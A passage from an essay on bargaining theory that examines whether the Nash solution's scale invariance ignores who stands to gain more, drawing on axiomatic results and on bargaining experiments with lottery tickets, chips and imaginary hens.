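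Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that passes in every problem. Any agreement that beat it in the way just described would have a larger product of gains, since swapping the parties' gains doesn't change the product. But the Nash solution already has the largest product, and rescaling doesn't alter this. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail. In Mariotti's example, it gives the parties gains of about 0.78 and 0.69, although gains of 0.73 and 0.80 are also available.

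This defence of ignoring the scale has two weaknesses. First, its standard is very undemanding. If the piano is worth a hundred times as much to Ben, the fair coin still passes, with expected gains of 0.5 for Ana and 50 for Ben, although giving Ben the piano outright would increase his gain by another 50 and reduce Ana's by 0.5. Second, the argument depends on the arbitrator's ignorance, which is seldom complete. Ben's list of pupils is evidence, if poor, and on Mariotti's own account the arbitrator should use whatever evidence there is. Rachmilevitch's principle leads to the opposite advice, because it would keep Ana's share the same even if the arbitrator knew exactly how much more Ben wanted the piano.

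An arbitrator can learn only so much from the parties' own reports. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information*, studied a case in which each party privately knows its fallback, meaning how well it would do without a deal, and everyone knows that failing to agree would be wasteful. If the efficient deals lie on a straight line, as the lotteries over the piano do, then no procedure that always reaches an efficient deal can make the outcome depend on these fallbacks. Such a procedure never leaves a party with its fallback, so each party will report whatever fallback gets it the best deal, true or not. The arbitrator can still look for other evidence, such as what Ben earns from teaching.

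### When a new number means a new fact

Suppose the arbitrator has a file that lists Ben's utility for the piano as 1, and then receives a second file that lists it as 100. A different clerk may have written the second file using a different scale. Or both clerks may have used the same scale, and the second file may describe another Ben, who would benefit a hundred times as much from the piano. In either case, the second file gives the arbitrator the same triangle, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 100).

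Scale invariance requires the same decision in both cases. In the first, only the notation has changed, so nobody should object. In the second, the axiom implies that someone who stands to gain a hundred times more has no better claim to the piano. That may be right, but it is a moral judgment, and how von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed their numbers can't establish it. A solution whose only input is the triangle must give the same answer in both cases, so accepting the axiom in the first and rejecting it in the second requires adding information to the problem.

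Roth and Malouf point out that any theory that is defined entirely in terms of utility functions, but ignores their arbitrary features, must also ignore some substantive features of the alternatives. They used this in their experiments with lottery tickets, where tripling a player's prize changes the game in exactly the same way as changing the unit of that player's utility.

The scale carries information in Peitler's example, where the item is worth $100 to one person and $50 to the other. A solution that is scale-invariant and symmetric, and wastes nothing, must assign the item by a fair coin toss. The toss yields $75 of value on average, $25 less than giving the item to the first person.

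The loss occurs only if the two can't pay each other. If they can, the Nash solution gives the item to the first person, who pays the second $50, and both end up $50 better off. A defender of scale invariance might also say that $100 could just be the bid of someone with more money. That is a good reason to doubt that dollars measure how much people care, but not to ignore how much they care when there is a better measure.

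Peitler's advice to drop scale invariance when the units have a meaning should therefore apply to more than prices. More generally, a solution should ignore the scale of numbers that contain no comparison between the parties. The axiom is then a rule for handling incomplete data. It becomes a moral claim when someone applies the Nash solution to people whose gains we can compare, at least roughly, and defends it on the grounds that utility has no unit.

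### Bargaining theory without utilities

Describing the bargain in terms of agreements and preferences might avoid the problem, because there would be no scale to ignore. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, shows how much information is lost when a bargain is described only by utilities. He constructs five bargaining problems with the same feasible set, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). In one, two risk-neutral people divide $4. In another, the first person can get up to $16 and the second up to $4, and the first person's utilities are a quarter of the dollar amounts. In a third, the parties divide four apples and four bananas.

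The Nash solution is (2, 2) in all five problems. This means $2 each in the first, an average of $8 for one person and $2 for the other in the second, and something like two apples and two bananas each in the third. All five are symmetric in Nash's sense, though only the people dividing $4 are clearly in the same position.

In *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992) restated the theory without utilities. In their version, a bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, the outcome if there is no agreement, and each party's preferences. In *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, Grant and Kajii explain the solution as an agreement immune to objections. Ben can object to an agreement by demanding a different one, at some risk that the talks break down. His objection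 fails if Ana would rather insist on the original agreement, at the same risk, than give him what he demands.

In the pie example, the Nash solution gives Ana two thirds. Ben would accept a risk of breakdown of up to about 18 per cent to get half. Ana would accept up to 25 per cent to keep her two thirds instead of settling for half, so she can stand firm against any risk Ben is willing to run. For the same reason, if they started from an even split, Ana could successfully object and demand two thirds. Each figure comes from one person's own choices between lotteries, so the units of their utilities don't affect the result.

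De Clippel objects that the symmetry axiom in this restatement reintroduces utilities. Whenever some choice of von Neumann-Morgenstern functions makes the feasible set symmetric, the axiom requires equal utilities under those functions. For the item worth $100 to one person and $50 to the other, we can choose functions that give each of them 1 for having it. The axiom then implies equal odds, regardless of what the item is worth to each of them.

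De Clippel's own version uses a weaker condition, anonymity, which requires only that if the parties swap both their possible bundles and their preferences, their outcomes swap too. It doesn't make a car equivalent to a coin just because each is the best thing somebody can get. De Clippel keeps efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a few technical conditions, and shows that many solutions still satisfy all of these. To single out the Nash solution, the paper adds an axiom that the solution must be the same for any two problems that differ only in how the parties rank things they can't get in this bargain.

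Together these axioms imply that both parties have equal odds of getting their prize whenever the only possibilities are a prize for one party, a prize for the other, or nothing for either. De Clippel discusses an example of John Roemer's in which one party could get a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce. Under the Nash solution, a fair coin decides who gets their prize. Roemer expected the agreement to give much better odds to the party who could win only the dollar. De Clippel, in that party's place, would let the other have the car for certain, because a stranger's free Rolls-Royce is worth more to de Clippel than a dollar. The theory excludes this preference by assuming that both parties are selfish. Roemer and de Clippel both find the fair coin implausible, but they would move the odds in opposite directions.

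These restatements answer part of the objection, because they include the prizes in the description and so allow a solution to depend on them. De Clippel constructs one that does. For cash prizes of $100 and $50, it gives the first party a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, which equalizes their expected winnings. The full set of axioms implies equal odds, but this solution satisfies all of them except independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who favours equal odds must therefore defend particular claims about agreements and preferences, and can no longer present those claims as a matter of notation.

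But preferences don't show whose gain is larger. A model that contains only preferences over the available lotteries represents Ben the same way whether he teaches piano or just wants something to put his plants on. The two Bens would probably give up different amounts of money or holiday for the piano, but money and holiday are not part of the bargain, and de Clippel's additional axiom excludes them.

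### Why rankings are not enough

The clerks' argument may seem to require too much, because a solution that ignores every change in the numbers that leaves preferences alone would have to ignore more than a change of unit. If we know only how each party ranks the available agreements, we could square Ana's utilities, or take their square roots, and the results would still represent her ranking.

Shapley (1967) argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a theory of bargaining can't work with rankings alone. De Clippel gives two functions we can use to check this for the piano. One replaces each of Ana's utilities a with 2a/(1 + a), and the other replaces each of Ben's utilities b with b/(2 − b). Both functions keep 0 and 1 fixed and increase between them, so neither cousin's ranking changes.

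1. A lottery that gives Ana the piano with probability p used to be the point (p, 1 − p). It is now (2p/(1 + p), (1 − p)/(1 + p)).
2. The new coordinates still add up to 1, so the efficient lotteries lie on the same line as before, and the feasible set is the same triangle.
3. The lotteries have moved along the line, however. The fair coin was at (0.5, 0.5) and is now at about (0.67, 0.33).
4. A solution defined on utility pairs must pick the same point as before, because it is the same triangle with the same disagreement point. A solution that depends only on rankings must pick the same lottery as before.
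5. Both can hold only if the chosen lottery hasn't moved, which requires 2p/(1 + p) = p. The only answers are p = 0 and p = 1.

So an efficient solution based on rankings has to give the piano outright to one of the cousins. Safra and Samet's *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* lists all the possibilities for two parties, and none is a compromise: one party or the other gets as much as possible while its counterpart gains nothing, neither gains anything, or both get their best possible result at once, which isn't feasible. Oddly, the difficulty disappears with more people. Shapley found an efficient and symmetric solution for three parties that uses only rankings, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups.

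A solution for two parties therefore needs more information than rankings, and Nash's theory gets it from choices between lotteries. These choices determine the shape of a person's utility function, which is how large each gain in utility is relative to that person's other gains. In the pie example, Ana gets two thirds if Ben's utility follows the square root of his share, and half if it rises in proportion to his share, even though Ben ranks the slices in the same order in both cases. Shapley thought this was realistic, because bargainers have to decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it".

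The clerks' argument does not apply to the shape. Unlike the unit, the shape is a fact about each person's preferences over lotteries, so both clerks would record the same one.

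## Does the Nash solution compare the parties after all?

Multiplying Ben's utilities by a larger number moves the utilitarian solution towards him and the equal-gain solution away from him, so the two might meet at some number. In the pie example, where Ana's utility is her share x and Ben's is √(1 − x), the utilitarian solution gives Ana 0.75 of the pie and the equal-gain solution gives her 0.618. If we multiply Ben's utilities by about 1.155, both solutions give her 0.667, which is her share under the Nash solution.

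This holds for other problems too. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with showing, in 1959, that some rescaling always makes the utilitarian, equal-gain and Nash solutions coincide. Shapley later proved a slightly more general version. So the Nash solution, which was supposed to avoid comparing the parties, picks the same agreement as two solutions that do compare them, provided we use the right weights.

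### Where the weights come from

Suppose we multiply Ana's gain, gA, by a positive weight wA, and Ben's gain, gB, by a positive weight wB. The equal-gain solution then requires wA × gA = wB × gB. If each weight is 1 divided by that party's gain under the Nash solution, both weighted gains equal 1 at the Nash solution, so it meets this condition.

The second step in the proof of Nash's theorem rescaled the utilities in this way, and the third step showed that no feasible pair of gains then adds up to more than 2. The Nash solution gives each party a gain of 1, for a total of 2, so it also maximises the weighted sum.

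In the pie example, the weights from that proof are 1.5 for Ana and √3 for Ben. The weighted gains are 1.5x and √3 × √(1 − x), and both equal 1 when x = 2/3. Their sum is largest when 1.5 = √3/(2√(1 − x)), which also gives x = 2/3. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and √3/1.5 is about 1.155, the ratio we started with.

Whatever weights we use, only the Nash solution can both equalize the parties' weighted gains and maximize their sum. Suppose an agreement gives each party a weighted gain of c, and no agreement has a weighted sum above 2c. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2c have a product of at most c², so this agreement has the largest product of weighted gains. By scale invariance, it also has the largest product of unweighted gains, so it is the Nash solution.

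Shapley treated this as a test of any acceptable outcome, which must be both efficient and equitable under some scaling of the utilities. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the weights as hypothetical exchange rates between the players' utilities. If Ana and Ben could transfer utility to each other at these rates, no other division of the pie would increase the total, and sharing the total equally would require no transfer.

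The weights also suggest why the Nash solution can look like a reasonable compromise. Rachmilevitch's *The Nash Bargaining Solution* (2023) describes two complaints that people make when they bargain. One is that it's unfair for me to gain so little when you gain so much. The other is that you should do me a favour, because you would lose little and I would gain a lot. On the weighted scale, neither cousin can make either complaint about the Nash agreement. On any other scale, the agreement lies between the utilitarian and equal-gain ones when there are two parties, but it may not when there are three. If an item is worth 100, 10 and 1 to three people, the Nash solution gives each a one-third chance of getting it, so the middle person's expected gain is 3.3, compared with nothing under the utilitarian solution and about 0.9 under the equal-gain solution.

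### A comparison or a by-product?

When the clerk writes Ben's utility for the piano as 100, a fair coin gives Ana an expected gain of 0.5 and Ben one of 50. Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 0.02, so a hundred units of Ben's utility count for as much as one of Ana's. When the clerk writes 1, both weights are 2. The weighted gains are equal in both cases. Anyone who applies the Nash solution therefore acts as if both cousins gained the same amount, whether Ben would lose half his pupils without the piano or would hardly play it.

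Calling this a judgement about Ana and Ben would be odd, because nothing we could learn about the size of Ben's gain would correct it. The weights can also change even if we learn nothing new about either cousin. In the earlier example, adding the option of giving Ben a key to Ana's hall moved the Nash solution from gains of 0.75 each to gains of 1 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. The weights had been equal, but Ben's became 1.43 times Ana's, although neither cousin cared any more or less about the piano than before. Aumann, another game theorist, calls such numbers "comparison weights", but the calculation produces them without anyone having to supply a comparison. Shapley similarly called utility comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept".

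The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* argues instead that the Nash solution does compare people, based on the condition for maximizing the product of the parties' gains. At the Nash solution, the ratio of marginal utility to total gain is the same for both parties. In the pie example, one more hundredth of the pie would increase Ana's gain by about 1.5 per cent, and giving it up would reduce Ben's by about 1.5 per cent. If someone with a differently shaped utility function replaces Ben, Ana's share usually changes. So her share depends on how her partner differs from her, for example on whether a second slice adds more, relative to the first, for her partner than for her.

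The Nash solution does compare the parties, but in percentages. If one employee gets a 5 per cent raise and another gets 10 per cent, we can say whose raise is proportionally larger without knowing who got more money. The claim that Ben has more at stake than Ana is about amounts, which the Nash solution does not compare. The essay also acknowledges that, by its standard, any rule that equates some function of the parties' utilities compares people in a subtle way, which makes the conclusion less damaging to the Nash solution in particular.

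I find the essay's other complaint more serious, which is that comparisons return "through a back door" while the parties' needs are still left out. If percentages are what count, a party in great need may even do worse because of that need.

### How having more to lose can lower a party's share

Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 to divide, and each one's utility rises in proportion to the money they receive. If they fail to agree, Ana still has $40 from elsewhere and Ben has nothing. Writing b for Ben's share, the Nash solution maximises b × (100 − b − 40), so Ben gets $30 and Ana gets $70. Each gains half of the $60 that an agreement adds, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions give the same division. If Ben also had to pay a $40 penalty for failing to agree, he would have more to lose, and his share under the Nash solution would fall to $10.

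*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that not every fallback has this effect. If Ana gets the $40 while the dispute lasts, as a striker gets strike pay, it belongs in the disagreement point. But if she can get it only by leaving to deal with somebody else, and she and Ben are equally patient, they still split the money evenly. She would get about $50 by staying, so Ben can ignore her threat to leave for $40. An outside offer of $60, however, would raise Ana's share to $60 and leave Ben $40. The survey notes that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside offers, though their model was not strictly comparable.

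#### Aversion to risk

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the more risk-averse a bargainer is, the more the other side gets, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Ben's Nash share of the pie is a half with proportional utility, a third with the square root and a quarter with the cube root. His corresponding Kalai-Smorodinsky shares are 0.5, 0.38 and 0.32.

Someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday might well have a utility function like the cube root, because most of the benefit comes from the first slice and a gamble that could end with no pie is frightening. A well-fed but timid person could have the same function. The Nash solution treats them identically, giving each a smaller share than it would give someone less averse to risk.

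Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the theorem depends on the bargainers' attitudes to the worst risks. One bargainer can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown, or in something about as bad, and still get a better deal against every opponent. In this comparison, the fear of ending up with very little weakens a party, and people with more to lose have more reason for that fear.

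It is still strange that attitudes to risk affect how a pie is divided, because the agreed division contains no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, object to the usual explanation, that each side fears the talks may fail, because Nash's model doesn't include a probability of failure. They redo the analysis with Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which people can dislike risk and still value every extra dollar equally. If both bargainers are risk-averse in this sense, making them more risk-averse doesn't change how they divide the money. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can't separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money, so we can't tell whether Ben gets a third of the pie because he dislikes risk or because a small slice satisfies him.

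Having more to lose can also help a party. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A risk-averse party then needs better terms to accept the risk.

Suppose the cousins want to open a shop and will draw lots between two plans. Ana's plan would make money for her but cost Ben $10,000. Ben's plan would earn him $10,000 and leave Ana where she is now. If losing $10,000 would be as bad for Ben as gaining it would be good, the Nash solution gives Ana's plan a 25 per cent chance. If the loss would be three times as bad as the gain would be good, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent. Here the solution does protect the party with more to lose, but it does so by comparing Ben's loss with his own possible gain, not with anything that happens to Ana.

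#### Impatience and fear of breakdown

Nash's axioms don't describe how the parties bargain. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents two models in which they take turns making offers. The parties want to agree in the first model because they prefer to settle sooner, and in the second because the talks might break down after any refusal.

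In the first model, Ana and Ben divide a pie, and each person's utility is proportional to their share. Suppose a round of delay reduces the value of any share by 1 per cent for Ana and 3 per cent for Ben, perhaps because his rent is due. Let a be the share Ana asks for on her turn and b the share Ben asks for on his.

1. Ana has to leave Ben as much as he would get by refusing and making his own offer a round later. This gives 1 − a = 0.97b.
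2. Ben has to do the same for Ana, so 1 − b = 0.99a.
3. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.03/(1 − 0.97 × 0.99), or about 0.76.

Ana gets about three quarters of the pie. If Ben makes the first offer, she gets slightly less, but this difference disappears as the rounds get shorter. Ben has more at stake in a quick agreement, so he gets about a quarter of the pie instead of the half he would get if they were equally patient.

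In the second model, the parties don't mind delay itself, but the fear of breakdown gives them a reason to agree. As the risk of breakdown in each round shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the Nash solution, with breakdown as the disagreement point. Risk aversion therefore hurts Ben as it does in Nash's theory. The effect is less reliable in the first model, and *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* derives cases in which risk aversion increases a bargainer's payoff.

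These models explain scale invariance better than the notation does. Ben decides whether to accept an offer by comparing it with what he expects to get if he refuses. Multiplying both by ten doesn't change his decision, and Ana only needs him to gain enough to accept. If both parties are purely self-interested, neither compares Ben's gain with Ana's.

### The worker who might starve

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1970 to treating such results as socially desirable. In his example, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking's essay repeats, unemployed workers accept subhuman wages because they might otherwise starve. The Nash solution measures their gains from that fallback, whether or not the fallback is fair.

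Suppose a day's work produces $100, the employer's utility is proportional to profit, and the worker's utility is the square root of the day's income. Under the Nash solution, a worker with no other income gets a wage of about $33. If the same worker could claim $25 a day in unemployment benefit, which stops when the job starts, the wage would be about $59. The job increases the worker's utility by 5.8 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. We can compare these gains without comparing utility between people, because both come from the same person's utility function. Without the benefit, the worker gains more than twice as much utility from the job but gets little more than half the wage.

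One reply is that the Nash solution was never meant to determine what the worker deserves. Binmore and colleagues say in their survey that the theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. They use the Nash solution to predict what rational bargainers will agree to, and a theory that predicted good wages for starving workers would probably be wrong. They also set aside how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, but one could defend an arbitrator who uses the Nash solution in a similar way. An employer who expects to keep $67 by bargaining has no reason to accept an arbitrator who would leave only $41, so an arbitrator who needs both sides' consent may have to follow their bargaining positions.

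I think this reply succeeds, but it gives up a lot. If the solution only predicts what the worker or the employer will accept, nobody can cite it to show that $33 is fair, or that Ana should insist on a fair coin toss when she is wondering whether to let Ben have the piano.

Sen's objection also applies to the equal-gain solution, because it too measures gains from the fallback. It would pay the worker less without the benefit, even with a perfect common scale. So making a solution sensitive to the size of the gains is not enough to answer his objection.

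Other considerations may have nothing to do with utility. In another example from the essay, two people with identical utility functions are on holiday when one of them finds $100. Only the other has the passport they need to exchange it. The Nash solution divides the money equally, but both might agree that the finder deserves more. According to the essay, inheritance customs also often divide an estate equally and give little or no weight to which heir needs it more. An executor could use this custom to defend tossing a fair coin for the piano, without bargaining theory.

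### Giving one party a larger exponent

Someone who likes the Nash solution but wants to favour Ben could use the weighted Nash solution, which drops the symmetry axiom and maximises gA^α × gB^β, where α and β are positive. Suppose the exponents are 1 for Ana and 100 for Ben. For the piano, we then maximise p × (1 − p)^100, where p is Ana's chance of getting it. The maximum is at p = 1/101, so Ben gets the piano with probability 100/101.

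The weighted solution is still scale-invariant, for the same reason as the ordinary one. An arbitrator who thinks the piano matters a hundred times more to Ben can express this by giving him a larger exponent, even though multiplying his utilities by a hundred would not change the outcome.

But the theory does not require exponents to track stakes. An arbitrator who picks 100 for this reason has already compared the parties' units of utility and needs independent grounds for doing so. There is also no obvious way to turn the comparison into an exponent. If we double Ben's utilities in the pie example, the utilitarian solution gives him the whole pie, whereas doubling his exponent gives him half.

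Economists usually interpret the exponents as bargaining power, though people have also used them for other things, such as a person's confidence in each of several moral theories. In the model where delay reduces the value of a deal, Binmore and colleagues derive the exponents from patience, with each party's exponent equal to 1 divided by its discount rate. If a round of delay reduces the value by 1 per cent for Ana and 3 per cent for Ben, her exponent is about three times his. If Ben is in a hurry because he can't pay his rent without a deal, he gets the smaller exponent.

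## What do people do when they can see who stands to gain more?

A scale-invariant solution predicts that doubling what one person earns from every unit won't change how two people divide the units. Economists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with students and small sums of money. The prediction usually fails when each person can see what the other would earn.

### Sixty poker chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, seated 60 male undergraduates in pairs across a table. Ten pairs would get a dollar only if they agreed how to divide it, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs had the same task, except that one player could take no more than 60 cents. They also split the dollar equally, as the Nash solution predicts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the restricted player only 37.5 cents.

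The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. If utility rises in proportion to money, this is the dollar problem with one player's utilities multiplied by 0.6 and the other's by 1.2. Any scale-invariant, symmetric solution that wastes nothing therefore gives each player 30 chips, which was the hypothesis Nydegger and Owen set out to test. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player for whom a chip was worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so each player earned 40 cents.

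With money as the common scale, the utilitarian solution would have given all 60 chips to the player who could get 2 cents for each, for a total of $1.20. An even split of the chips would have earned 90 cents in total, and the pairs settled for 80. They responded to the difference in what the chips were worth by giving fewer chips to the player who could gain more. Nydegger and Owen concluded that people compare each other's gains whenever they can, and that these pairs did so using money.

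It is hard to defend the Nash solution here by arguing that money isn't utility. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on these experiments, game theorists did dislike early designs of this kind because the designs assumed that everybody had the same utility function, while the theory attributes all differences between bargainers to differences in utility. But if each player's utility is some power of the money they get, such as the square root, the Nash solution still gives them 30 chips each as long as both have the same exponent. For the player with the 1-cent chips to get 40 and the other 20, the first player's exponent would have to be twice the second's in all ten pairs.

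Roth and Malouf point out that meeting face to face creates social pressure, which can easily outweigh a few cents. They suspect this is why the results didn't vary at all across the ten pairs.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf's 1979 lottery-ticket experiment, with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, avoided both problems. Players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged messages and proposals anonymously. If they failed to agree on how to divide the tickets, neither could win anything.

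Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why this design makes attitudes to risk irrelevant. They affect a choice only when there are at least three possible outcomes, as when someone chooses between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $5 or nothing. The lottery game has only two outcomes, the prize or nothing, so timid and reckless players both want more tickets. The feasible set is the same triangle as for Ana and Ben's piano, whatever the prizes are.

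Any solution that is symmetric, efficient and scale-invariant predicts that the players will split the tickets equally, even if one prize is three times as large as the other. It also predicts that finding out the other player's prize will not change the split.

The second prediction failed, and the first held only when the players couldn't see each other's prizes. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prizes, and these pairs split the tickets about equally. In the other eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes. When both could win $1, these pairs also split the tickets equally on average. When one could win $1.25 and the other $3.75, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 per cent of the tickets on average, a lead of 34.6 percentage points. That player's expected winnings were about 84 cents, and the other's were about $1.23. Equal expected winnings would have required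 a 75 to 25 split, a lead of 50 points.

Roth reports that the agreements clustered around two divisions, equal tickets and equal money. Many pairs seem to have settled on one or the other, so the average is slightly misleading because it makes the players look as if they compromised between the two.

The experiment refutes the combination of scale invariance, symmetry, efficiency and self-interest, rather than scale invariance alone. Economists usually assume self-interest when they apply the Nash solution, but the triangle represents the players' utilities only if each player cares only about their own prize. A player who hates being treated unequally might value half the tickets less after learning that the other player could win three times as much. The feasible set would then have a different shape, and a scale-invariant solution could choose an unequal split.

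### What people try to make equal

Players who know both prizes can also argue from the difference between them, which might have changed the result even if money had no special importance. Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which the players could exchange for money afterwards. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the decisive condition, in which players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. These players could make every argument about chips that earlier players had made about dollars, but they still split the lottery tickets about equally, however many chips each could win.

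In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf had players divide chips instead of lottery tickets. In some pairs, a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. When both players knew this, the one with the 1-cent chips received about 42 more chips on average. Of the 41 agreements in this condition that wasted nothing, 37 split the chips equally, split the money equally, or fell somewhere in between.

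The more surprising result came from players who knew only what their own chips were worth. In one game, either player could have up to 100 chips, and every chip for one meant one fewer for the other. In another, the first player could have up to 150 chips and the second up to 75, and every chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. The second game multiplies the first player's possible gains by 1.5 and the second player's by 0.75. If players would split the chips 50-50 in the first game, scale invariance predicts that the first player will get 75 and the second 37.5 in the second game. Most pairs agreed on 50 chips each in both games.

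This casts doubt on the apparent success of scale invariance in 1979. Players who couldn't see each other's prizes may have divided the tickets equally because tickets were the only thing both could see. The same rule would explain why players with hidden chip values divided the chips equally. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, summarises the experiments as a ranking of norms. People tend to equalise money if both sides know enough to do so, lottery tickets if they can't equalise money, and chips only if they can't equalise either.

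People usually accept unequal gains when equality would leave one player with less and the other with no more. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, both players had the same prizes, but one could receive at most 60 per cent of the lottery tickets and the other at most 30 per cent. Both could have their maximum at once. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30 per cent, and only one agreed on the equal-gain solution of 30 per cent each.

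### Who has to know about the larger prize?

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew the two prizes or neither knew the other's. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effects of each player's knowledge by giving one player a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5, and varying which of them knew both prizes. It also varied whether the players knew what the other had been told. The $5 player now needed 80 per cent of the tickets for both players to have equal expected winnings.

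Roth reports that agreements clustered around this division only if the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew both, agreements clustered around an equal split, as they did when neither player knew both. The player with more to gain therefore didn't usually give way unprompted.

Players could tell each other their prizes. Crawford reports that when the $5 player knew the other player had seen both prizes, the $20 player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them eventually accepted half the tickets. The $20 players would have had no reason to hide their prize if they had only wanted a fair result. They seem to have understood that the other player could use its size to argue for a larger share of the tickets.

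Using that argument was risky. The lecture slides give the percentage of games that ended without agreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other had been told | Players didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Talks broke down most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and couldn't be sure what the other player knew. If a $20 player expressed doubt that anyone would be playing for just $5, the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was sincere or a bluff. In the conditions where players didn't know what the other had been told, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but they reached agreement less often, so on average they gained nothing from knowing about the larger prize.

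Roth and Schoumaker suggest that information about prizes works by changing what bargainers expect each other to accept. To test this, they had people with prizes of $40 and $10 play 25 games, the first 15 against a computer that the players took for a person. The computer steered some players towards an equal split of the tickets and others towards 80 per cent for the player with the $10 prize. In the last 10 games, the players bargained with each other, with their recent results on display, and those who had come to expect different divisions got different payoffs. So bargainers may agree on equal money partly because each expects the other to hold out for it, and such agreements are only weak evidence of what either thinks is fair.

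### Hens in Paris and Tokyo

A much larger experiment has since confirmed the basic result. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, studied 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs the experimenters bought for real money. When every hen laid one egg and the players were otherwise in the same position, about nine in ten pairs split the hens equally. When one player's hens laid two eggs each, most agreements gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so that both earned the same.

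Across the whole experiment, with other differences between the players held constant, a player received about 16 fewer hens for each additional egg per hen. Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment in 2018 with plain tokens, in case the farm story had influenced people. The player whose tokens were worth more again received fewer.

The experiment also helps show whether players prefer equal gains or equal earnings, which the earlier ones could not. In those, both players would have had the same if they failed to agree, usually nothing, so equal gains meant equal earnings. In this one, some of the farmers had much better fallbacks than their partners. About 46 per cent of agreements gave both players equal earnings, while only 24 per cent gave them equal gains over their fallbacks. The Nash solution matched 28 per cent and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution 13 per cent. (These figures overlap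 because the solutions sometimes coincide.) This suggests that many players cared more about how much each ended up with than about how much each gained from the deal.

Some players even accepted less than their fallback, the amount they would have earned without a deal. In one version, a player with a fallback of 120 cents or yen could get only 100 from an equal division. Equal earnings became less common as this sacrifice grew. They made up 32 per cent of agreements when the sacrifice was 17 per cent of the better-placed player's fallback, about 19 per cent when it was 44 per cent, and none when it was 62 per cent. The rule that came closest to the agreements on average was the one Navarro and Veszteg call "deal-me-out". It divides earnings equally unless this would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback.

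In all of these experiments, seeing that one player had more to win changed the agreement to that player's disadvantage. Someone who thinks Ben should get the piano because it would do more for him can cite these experiments against scale invariance, but not in favour of the utilitarian solution. If Ana and Ben bargained like these students and could see that Ben's gain was larger, they would reduce his chance of getting the piano.

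There are good reasons to doubt that people would behave the same way outside the laboratory. A player who wins $3.75 instead of $1.25 in an experiment is lucky, but doesn't necessarily need the money more or care more about it. Between two students who have never met, equal money also means roughly equal benefit. Ben has more to gain because he will lose half his pupils without a piano, and no experimenter put anyone in that position. The sums were also small. Participants in Paris earned about 11 euros on average, plus 7 for turning up, and a person who gives up 17 per cent of a fallback worth about a euro might not do the same with a salary.

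### Grapefruit, avocados and the reasons for wanting them

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) instead asked people how to divide goods justly between others. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer one extra multiple-choice problem at the end of their entrance examination.

In each version of the main problem, Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and can't trade afterwards. In the first version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both want the fruit only for the vitamin, and the more the better.

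It makes sense to give Smith all the avocados, so the difficulty is how to divide the grapefruit. If having no fruit is the disagreement point, the Nash, utilitarian and relative utilitarian solutions all give every grapefruit to Jones, who then gets 1,200 milligrams while Smith gets 600. The equal-gain and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith four, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Most respondents (82 per cent) chose this division, and only 2 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

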